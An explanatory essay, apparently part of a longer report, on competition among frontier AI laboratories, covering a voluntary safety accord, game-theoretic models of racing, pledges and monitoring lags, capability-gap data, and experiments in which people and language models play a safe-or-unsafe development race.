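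The government has not relied on the accord alone. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies, and that a new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. The Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, so Lyon's account may fit better than the theory of pre-emption. The accord is unlikely to have displaced a federal law that the president was unwilling to sign, though it may have reduced the pressure on him to change his mind.

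### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves so little

Even if every company kept its pledge, the AI race might continue at the same speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 preprint by the economist Li Gan, compares pledges and audits with a single rule that limits research at every laboratory.

In Gan's model, takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year's accumulation at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, although it also spends longer at each one.

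In the model, the cumulative hazard, *H*, is the total danger over the takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Reducing *H* by 0.01 raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 1 percent, because the laboratory is more likely to survive to receive it.

Suppose one of three racing laboratories considers waiting another month. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the payoff arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize. The laboratory accounts for only a third of the industry's danger. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three would reduce *H* by at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. With *N* laboratories, this threshold is

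*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake.

Under a common rule, no laboratory falls behind by slowing down and the reduction in danger counts in full, so the threshold is *r*, or 0.0025. The rule therefore keeps slowing development long after a racing laboratory would have stopped doing so. It cuts capability research from half of computing power to 0.06 percent, which lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69.

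Suppose one laboratory promises to go at the common rule's pace and keeps its word. Its own share of the danger almost disappears, but the other two still produce theirs. If they didn't react, *H* would fall from 1.39 to 0.94, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 61 percent. In the model, they reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, which brings the probability down to 57 percent. A common rule would bring it down to 5.8 percent, so the single laboratory's pledge achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that binding all three would.

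A laboratory that makes the promise alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. If all three made the same promise, each would still gain by secretly breaking it. A laboratory also can't count on its rivals to slow down in response. In Gan's model, they may react to a small amount of restraint by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the rest of what they have at stake.

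| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| One keeps to the common rule's pace | 0.06% for that laboratory, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, with 25% of computing power on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

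One arrangement devotes 25 percent of computing power to safety, and the others devote 5 percent. If a common rule also required 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

### Audits and open research

Gan treats the accord's audits as a way to increase safety work. Suppose the audits led every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent. A laboratory would still gain as much as before from arriving early, but it would gain less from delaying because development had become safer. The laboratories would then put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. This would speed up the race, although the risk would still fall.

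Laboratories would also offset part of the benefit if audits made safety research more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. The laboratories would then increase the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would rise to 66 percent. Making the accord's four layers legally binding would not change this incentive.

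The model doesn't measure how well auditors catch dangerous behavior. It also leaves out auditors with the power to stop a training run, who would directly affect how fast a laboratory could go. The accord doesn't give auditors that power, although a later law could.

Gan finds that publishing every capability discovery immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory could use its rivals' discoveries at once, none could get ahead, so speeding up would not improve a laboratory's chance of winning, which would stay at one in three. Each laboratory's research would also make its rivals' systems more capable, and so would add to the danger from all of them. A laboratory deciding whether to speed up would then count the whole increase in danger, and its threshold would fall to *r*.

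Publishing every finding closes the capability gap between teams. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a race becomes more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities, but that result need not apply here because the teams in the model learn only how large the gap is. To close it, laboratories would have to publish the training methods and experimental results that they now guard, not just benchmark scores.

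Laboratories would also have little reason to start sharing everything. A laboratory that kept one important finding to itself would regain a head start, as would one that published everything six months late. Gan's result also leaves out foreign developers, who could read the published findings without publishing their own. It describes how laboratories would behave once they all shared everything, but not how to get them to do so.

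### How much weight the model can bear

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit the assumed research share, the model can't provide independent evidence that the contest is that strong. In the model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't respond to the others along the way. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft.

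The difference between racing and a common rule is smaller when the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The racing threshold is then about 7 times the common rule's, compared with 33 times in the main case.

The contest for the prize also matters less at the lower risk. Removing it first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91 percent when the risk is 75 percent. Removing it after making each laboratory account for all the danger it causes closes 20 percent, compared with 39 percent. On average, the contest explains less than half of the gap at the lower risk, so making laboratories pay for the danger they impose on others, for instance through liability law, would be relatively more useful.

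If the risk is below about 12 percent, no level of competition can reproduce the assumed research share. Laboratories would choose to go faster than that share implies even without a prize, because they would bear so little of the danger themselves. The finding that a common rule achieves more than one laboratory's restraint seems more reliable than any of the percentages, because a lone laboratory controls only its own share of the danger.

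### Whether pledges lead to law

Critics say AI companies' calls for a slowdown commit them to nothing. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and OpenAI said an international organization should make coordinated slowing possible. Neither company promised to slow down or specified what would lead it to do so. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence accused both of using vague language to reassure people worried about AI while continuing to build it.

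It is hard to prove that a conditional pledge to slow down is insincere, because a laboratory that wants a joint slowdown but fears moving alone would make the same pledge as one that never intends to slow down. Someone who expects AI to go well with reasonable precautions can also want the option of a pause without wanting to use it yet. But even if two laboratories are sincere when each promises to slow down once the other has done so, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down.

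The accord is a stronger example for the critics. AI Central points out that the companies spent September asking for binding federal oversight, then agreed to less than any of them had publicly demanded. A company could sign a weak agreement and still support a strong law, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. On the day he signed it, Dario Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

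Defenders of pledges reply that voluntary practices often become legal requirements. Their best example is Anthropic's policy, which led other developers to adopt safety frameworks before California and New York required them by law. Legislators could see that companies were able to produce such frameworks, which presumably made it harder for the industry to call the requirement impractical. The accord could likewise lead to laws requiring outside audits.

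This defense doesn't account for limits on speed. California and New York adopted the idea that a developer should have a safety framework, but that practice did not limit speed. Anthropic's commitment to pause might have done so, but the company withdrew it when keeping it looked likely to become expensive. A law based on the accord's four layers would not limit speed either.

AI Central adds that such a law would favor the companies that wrote the accord, because they already have safety teams and board committees that smaller developers would have to pay to create. The FTC's chairman has raised a similar concern. In Gan's model, though, the race is slower when there are fewer competitors. With two laboratories, takeoff lasts almost 28 months and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. A law that drove out a leading competitor could therefore slow development by accident, although one that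 burdened only developers far behind the frontier would probably make little difference.

A conditional pledge could do more if the company specified its terms. The company could promise to limit its capability research to a given share of its computing power from a fixed date if named rivals signed the same promise. No company would then have to wait for another to move first. But each would still gain by secretly exceeding the limit, so the promise would achieve little unless the companies could check how much computing power the others were using for this research.

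## Whether rivals can see each other slow down

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". People who put verification first see this difficulty as the central problem. They think laboratories that already want a joint slowdown need a quick way to see what their rivals are doing.

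In the earlier example, two laboratories chose without seeing each other's choice. Each got 4 if both slowed down, 3 if it raced alone and 2 if both raced. Now suppose one laboratory can slow down first, and the other can see this and knows the decision can't be reversed. The second laboratory gets 4 by slowing down too and 3 by racing, so it slows down. The first can predict this and prefers 4 to the 2 it would get if both raced, so joint racing is no longer stable.

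All of this depends on the monitoring lag, the time between a laboratory changing its speed or capability and its rivals learning of it. During the lag, a laboratory that has slowed down loses ground to a rival that doesn't yet know it could safely do the same. A laboratory that has secretly sped up gains ground on a rival that thinks they are both holding back.

### Stopping in full view

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and its probability depends only on how advanced the leader is. If both stop before a disaster happens, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they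 have built.

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped at the same level. If the firm continues, its profit grows at a rate of, say, 0.5 a year, but it risks disaster. Continuing is worthwhile only while the hazard of disaster is below 0.5 a year. A hazard of 0.5, sustained for a year, is a 39 percent chance of disaster.

If the firms can see each other instantly, neither will go past that point. When they reach it together, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The two limits can be the same or far apart, depending on how the firms compete. For firms that split a prize according to their relative position, the race ends between 1.9 and 3.5 time units after it begins under one set of the paper's values.

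Even if each firm can see the other's progress perfectly, they stop later than they would if they decided together. Suppose each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, so that when both advance, each firm's profit grows at only 0.25. They would do best to agree to stop when the hazard reaches 0.25. But if one firm stopped there, its rival would carry on until the hazard reached 0.5, so both carry on. If the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year, stopping at 0.5 instead of 0.25 adds a year to the race and raises the total chance of disaster from 19 to 44 percent.

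### When the news is slow

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In their main example, the firms have already passed the point where each would stop if the other did. The hazard of disaster is now constant at 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and progress affects profits as before. If the time unit is a year, a disaster is more likely than not within the year. Measured in years of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10, the discounted value of earning that profit forever. Racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74, because the danger continues and the rival takes a growing share of the market.

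A firm that stops first therefore gives up 0.44 for a chance of reaching 10. With an average lag of *T* years, its rival gets the news at a rate of 1/*T*, and the value of stopping first is

0.74 + 9.26 × (1/*T*) / (1/*T* + 1.35).

This equals 1.18 when *T* is 15. If the average lag is longer, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If the lag is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

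If the news takes fifteen years on average, it has only about a 6 percent chance of arriving before a disaster, yet the gamble still breaks even because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. This fifteen-year limit is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it falls to 18 months if the firms discount at 1 instead of 0.1. A company with large bills due soon may act as if it had a high discount rate, and would then need much faster news than one that can wait for its profits.

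Even when the news is fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm prefers to stop second, because it can advance a little further before the news reaches it. In the example, this advantage is worth roughly 7.5 times the average lag in years when the lag is short, and each year of joint delay lowers each firm's payoff by 7.5. A firm that held out for much longer than the lag would therefore lose more than it could gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a wider class of races. If monitoring is fast enough, the expected distance by which the firms overshoot the perfect-sight limit is at most roughly proportional to the lag, provided that a rival's progress keeps hurting a firm and the hazard doesn't grow without bound.

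### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm is certain its rival would stop if stopping were in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh call this belief "trust". They weaken it by supposing that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They describe such a firm as irrational, but a laboratory sincerely convinced that the danger is small would act the same way.

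Two firms can coordinate in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. With an average lag of two years in the example, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, neither way works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms can stop on an agreed date, but neither will go first without one. Stopping and racing forever are both equilibria.
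- Above 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to race until it sees a stop. Endless racing is then no longer certain in any equilibrium, and it becomes less likely as trust rises. If each firm gives even odds that its rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4 percent.

These percentages are low because the example makes a joint stop so valuable. The more useful finding is that faster news has opposite effects on the two ways of coordinating, agreeing on a date and stopping first. The table shows what each choice is worth, in years of current profit, to a firm that thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The columns for an agreed date assume that a rational rival keeps to the date, and the column for stopping first assumes that a rational rival races until it sees the firm stop.

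| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first without an agreed date | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year lag, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped will probably cause a disaster first, so it stops on the agreed date. With a one-year lag, each firm does better to wait for proof, so neither stops and the agreement fails. That lag is still too long for either to gain by stopping first, so both race forever. With a six-month lag, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough, and early stopping becomes possible again. In the example, the agreed date fails once the average lag drops below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile once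 it drops below about 0.56 years.

At this level of trust, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is 90 percent with a six-month lag in news, and instant news lowers it only to 30 percent. If each firm saw a 50 percent chance that the other was rational, the limit would be below 1 percent even with a six-month lag.

The harmful middle stage also exists only for a narrow range of trust, from about 7 to 12 percent in this example. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed date fails, so faster news never leaves the firms without a way to stop. Below about 5 percent, no amount of monitoring helps. If the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the harmful range runs from about 16 to 27 percent. The result is therefore a weak argument against monitoring in general, but a better one against slightly improving monitoring between rivals that barely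 trust each other, especially if they have already settled on a date.

### Keeping pace with safety

In these examples, laboratories that stop never restart, whereas the pauses that real laboratories have tried or discussed are temporary. If laboratories can restart, the limit on how far they race no longer holds, because one may refuse to stop for fear that its rival will resume. But the threat to resume can also persuade both to stop earlier. A deployed system can also remain dangerous after its developer stops building a stronger one.

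Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard persists after a firm stops, bad news can lead the firm to carry on instead of stopping. Stopping only prevents the hazard from rising further, so the firm stops if the growth in the hazard, divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate, exceeds its profit growth. Suppose profit grows at 0.2, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.05 a year. If the hazard is now 0.1, the ratio is 0.25 and the firm stops. If the hazard is 0.4, the ratio is 0.1 and the firm carries on, because the existing danger already leaves it little expected future profit to protect.

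*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, lets firms change speed at any time and includes lasting danger. Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between those limits. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Pacing here means that both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

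Suppose that each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 2, each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by 1, and safety rises at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each makes half a unit less progress per unit of time, and each firm's profit growth falls by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If a leader slows alone, its rival's progress doesn't slow, so the leader's profit growth falls by 0.5 × 2, or 1.

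These two costs divide the possible hazards into three regimes:

| Constant hazard above the safety threshold | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a plan of always racing |

Below 0.5, each firm loses more from a joint slowdown than it gains from the reduced danger. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms are in an assurance game. In one of the paper's simulations, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until its rival draws level and then racing again. Slowing reduces the leader's payoff by only 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep it racing if it expects no response.

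Above 1, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing even if its rival never will, because slowing keeps the whole industry safe until the rival catches up. A firm exactly level with its rival can't do this, since the rival would push the frontier past the threshold anyway. So the third regime rules out racing only if a firm's plan must be its best choice from every position, including when it leads. Under a weaker test applied only to firms that start level, joint racing can pass at any hazard, which is why the earlier result allowed it at every lag.

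Firms that wait too long to slow down may no longer find pacing worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.8 and a discount rate of 3, joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8), or 0.357 times current profit, and joint pacing on the threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Firms already above the threshold must first pause, and their profit doesn't grow while the danger continues. Pausing is better than racing only if safety will catch up within about 0.1 time units. If safety rises half as fast as capability does in a race, it needs that long to catch up once the firms have raced for just 0.1 time units past the threshold. Beyond that point, both firms would choose to race forever, even though they can see each other perfectly.

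### How long a lag pacing can survive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* defines the lag as the time between a firm developing a model internally and releasing it. The rival sees the model at release, which is also when the model starts to affect profits and danger. Both firms promise to pace, and each will race forever if it sees that the other has broken the promise. A firm that cheats therefore races against a pacing rival during the lag and against a racing rival afterward.

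The value of cheating is the sum of what the firm earns in those two periods. During the lag, future profits lose value at a rate equal to the discount rate (3) plus the hazard (0.8) plus the damage from a rival advancing at half speed (0.5), minus the growth from the firm's own progress (2). That comes to 2.3. After the lag, the rival advances at full speed and does damage of 1, so the rate is 2.8. But the cheat has gained half a unit of capability for each unit of the lag and never loses this lead, so its later profits are exp(0.5*L*) times what they would be in a level race. With a lag of *L*, the value of cheating is

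*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−2.3*s*) d*s* + exp(0.5*L*) ∫_L^∞ exp(−2.8*s*) d*s*

= [1 − exp(−2.3*L*)]/2.3 + exp(−2.3*L*)/2.8

= 0.4348 − 0.0776 exp(−2.3*L*).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.357, the same as joint racing, so nobody cheats. As the lag grows, the value of cheating rises towards 0.435. Pacing is worth 0.4, which cheating matches when exp(−2.3*L*) is 0.448, at a lag of about 0.35. Pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than that. At the limit, a cheater would earn about 19 percent more than in a level race for as long as no disaster happened.

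The same calculation for other hazards shows how much the limit depends on the danger.

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Fear of disaster discourages cheating, so less monitoring is needed when a technology is more dangerous. If new evidence convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.8 instead of 0.6, they could tolerate a lag four times as long. Public evidence about danger can therefore partly make up for delays in learning what a rival is doing, a point that people who put verification first tend to neglect.

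The model's time unit has no fixed length, so its results in years depend on the firms' discount rate. If the firms discount at 30 percent a year, one unit is ten years, the hazard is 0.08 a year and the longest lag is about three and a half years. If they discount at 100 percent a year, the hazard is about 0.27 a year and the longest lag is just over one year. The calculation shows the direction of each factor's effect, but not whether the real gap between internal and released models is short enough. An evaluator inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

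In the model, rivals keep pacing because a single detected breach would lead to permanent racing. Such a harsh threat does no harm there because observations are late but never wrong. Real evidence about a laboratory's speed is much less exact, as METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. If rivals treated every such estimate as proof of cheating, an error could end a slowdown that everyone was respecting. A milder response would let a slowdown survive more errors but would also discourage less cheating.

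### A lag that was once short enough

A lag that is acceptable at the start of a pause may also become too long as the pause goes on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to stop advancing their systems when one is six months ahead. If the country behind secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, and it has less left to absorb as the gap closes.

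Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme would run faster later in the pause. By month 24, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. That leaves the other country less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, that spending exceeds what a country gains from the agreement once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9.

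Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that period also shrinks, the agreement fails sooner.

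### Where the assumptions matter

Both of the Fudenberg and Koh papers model only two firms. If everyone sees every stop at once, adding firms makes little difference, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and stop in turn. Adding firms does make trust harder. A firm that is 90 percent sure it can trust each of five rivals to stop, judging them independently, is only 59 percent sure it can trust all five, and the danger remains if even one never stops. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the number of competitors can also change the payoff from racing. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

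The modelled firms also know exactly how dangerous their technology is, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they can see the safety threshold too. Real laboratories disagree about both. If the hazard is 0.8 but one firm believes it is 0.4, that firm values joint racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it will race even if it can clearly see its rival holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and its variables include technological uncertainty, the capability gap, the winner's advantage and the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence.

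Each firm cares only about its own profits, so a disaster matters to it only because it would end those profits. A firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down, unless it trusted itself much more than its rival to build a safe system.

Perhaps the most important simplification is that safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, pacing could survive a lag of only 0.35 when safety advanced at 0.5 of the firms' maximum speed. If safety advanced at 0.6 of that speed, pacing would survive any lag, because each firm would give up much less by slowing to the speed of safety. Laboratories could therefore make their slowdown less dependent on monitoring by moving computing power from capability research to safety. But each would be tempted to leave the safety work to its rivals, so they might need to monitor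 each other's safety work instead. In Gan's example, safety research that both countries match and can verify extends the agreement from month 18.9 to 25.5.

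## How close the race is, and how people act when they can see the score

In the race models, publishing a ranking is most dangerous when rivals are nearly level and a small lead is likely to decide the winner. Whether this applies to AI depends on how close the developers are and on what people do when they learn they are behind.

### How close the developers are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes may be a company's new model passing its older one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro came out.

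Epoch AI's scores from mid-2026 also give a rough idea of how far behind some developers were. The last column shows the time between each model's release and the release of an earlier model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Released | Score | Earlier model that scored at least as high | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | None | None |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7 weeks |
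| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 6 months |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model at the time, so China was about six months behind the United States on this measure. Its score was 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro's, which implies a similar lag, because the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the American company xAI released a model that was further behind than Alibaba's, so the gap between two countries can be a poor guide to the gap between two companies.

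The four-month lag of freely downloadable (open-weight) models corresponds to an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the usual pace, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, so lags in months are only approximate.

The leading models are so close that Epoch AI's index can't reliably rank them. In one edition of its table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is half a point behind Claude Opus 4.6, and in another it is more than a point ahead. Rivals can learn from such published scores that they are close, but not who is ahead.

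Whether a seven-week lead counts as a near-tie depends on how much time a developer could save by dropping its precautions. If it could save three months, a seven-week lead would be about half the time saved, and according to *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that thought losing was as bad as a disaster would give up about half its safety. A six-month lead would be twice the time saved, so the leader could keep all its precautions. If dropping them saved a year, even a six-month lead would be only half the time saved. The leading American companies are therefore probably close enough for the critics' argument to apply, but this is less clear for the leading Chinese developers.

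The lead has changed often, which suggests that being ahead has not been very decisive so far. OpenAI led for a year, but its rivals caught up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing information about capabilities does less harm, and can even help, when small leads matter less.

However, the scores can't show what winning would be worth or whether a lead will matter more later. Suppose a company starts using AI to do research at twice the old pace, and its rival reaches the same point seven weeks later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 weeks at the old pace, so its lead in capability has doubled. If that stage also brings a large prize, a lead that would have meant little in 2025 could decide the race. A company may also have a larger lead than the index shows, because it can hold back its best model.

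### An experiment with a visible score

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the participants and told each to act for a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

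Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But anyone who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

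The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect a slightly higher payoff than two who always chose Safe. With a higher maximum, they did much better if both always chose Safe. But if one player always chose Safe, the other could gain about 70 percent by choosing Unsafe just once.

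The data did not support the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but from the second round on, both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

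The researchers looked for patterns in how players responded to each other after the planned tests had failed, so these exploratory findings are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if a rival had just chosen it.

### Whether falling behind made people reckless

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the paper's fullest statistical model, the effect of a player's position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The model's coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe.

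| Previous round | Change in odds for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 7% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who were behind were therefore more likely to choose Unsafe if both had just chosen Safe. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out each player's first move. After both players had chosen Unsafe, which was probably more common, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe.

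Falling behind could also have a real effect that doesn't show up in the data. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so people who are inclined to choose it tend to end up in the lead. They may make leaders look reckless even if being ahead makes people more careful. To separate the effect of a player's position from the player's existing inclination, researchers would have to assign some players a lead at random.

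The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe earnings at no risk. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could even expect to earn more by falling behind. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once in nine rounds would lose the race but keep 16.6 points, while a player who also chose Unsafe every round could expect only 6.8.

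In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who created it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm the losers of the race. The players therefore lacked one of the main reasons real laboratories might have to slow down together, which is the fear of being hurt by a rival's carelessness.

Every player could see the rival's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress, so the experiment cannot show whether players would have been more careful without that information.

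### People and language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the people from this experiment with seven language models that played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 percent.

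The researchers also measured which facts best predicted a player's next choice. For people, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap in progress for 14 percent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 51 and 4 percent. For GPT-5-nano, the gap accounted for 44 percent and the rival's move for 4 percent, although it chose Unsafe so rarely that its choices were hard to predict. People's choices were also only modestly predictable. The human figures don't independently confirm the first study, because they come from the same people.

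In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano seemed to behave as the critics would expect. It chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because frequent Unsafe play had put those players in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

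The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the task. In the models tested this way, changing the executive's described attitude to risk from most cautious to boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A separate check suggests some models may not follow the game properly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

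These comparisons are all exploratory and are weak evidence about how laboratories would behave. But they do show that players with the same information can respond very differently. Some copied their rivals while others mostly kept to one choice, so a published score is unlikely to affect every company in the same way.

### What happens in longer simulations

People have also acted out the AI race in a tabletop exercise called Intelligence Rising. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Its evidence comes from structured interviews in which the three lead facilitators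 recalled what they had seen.

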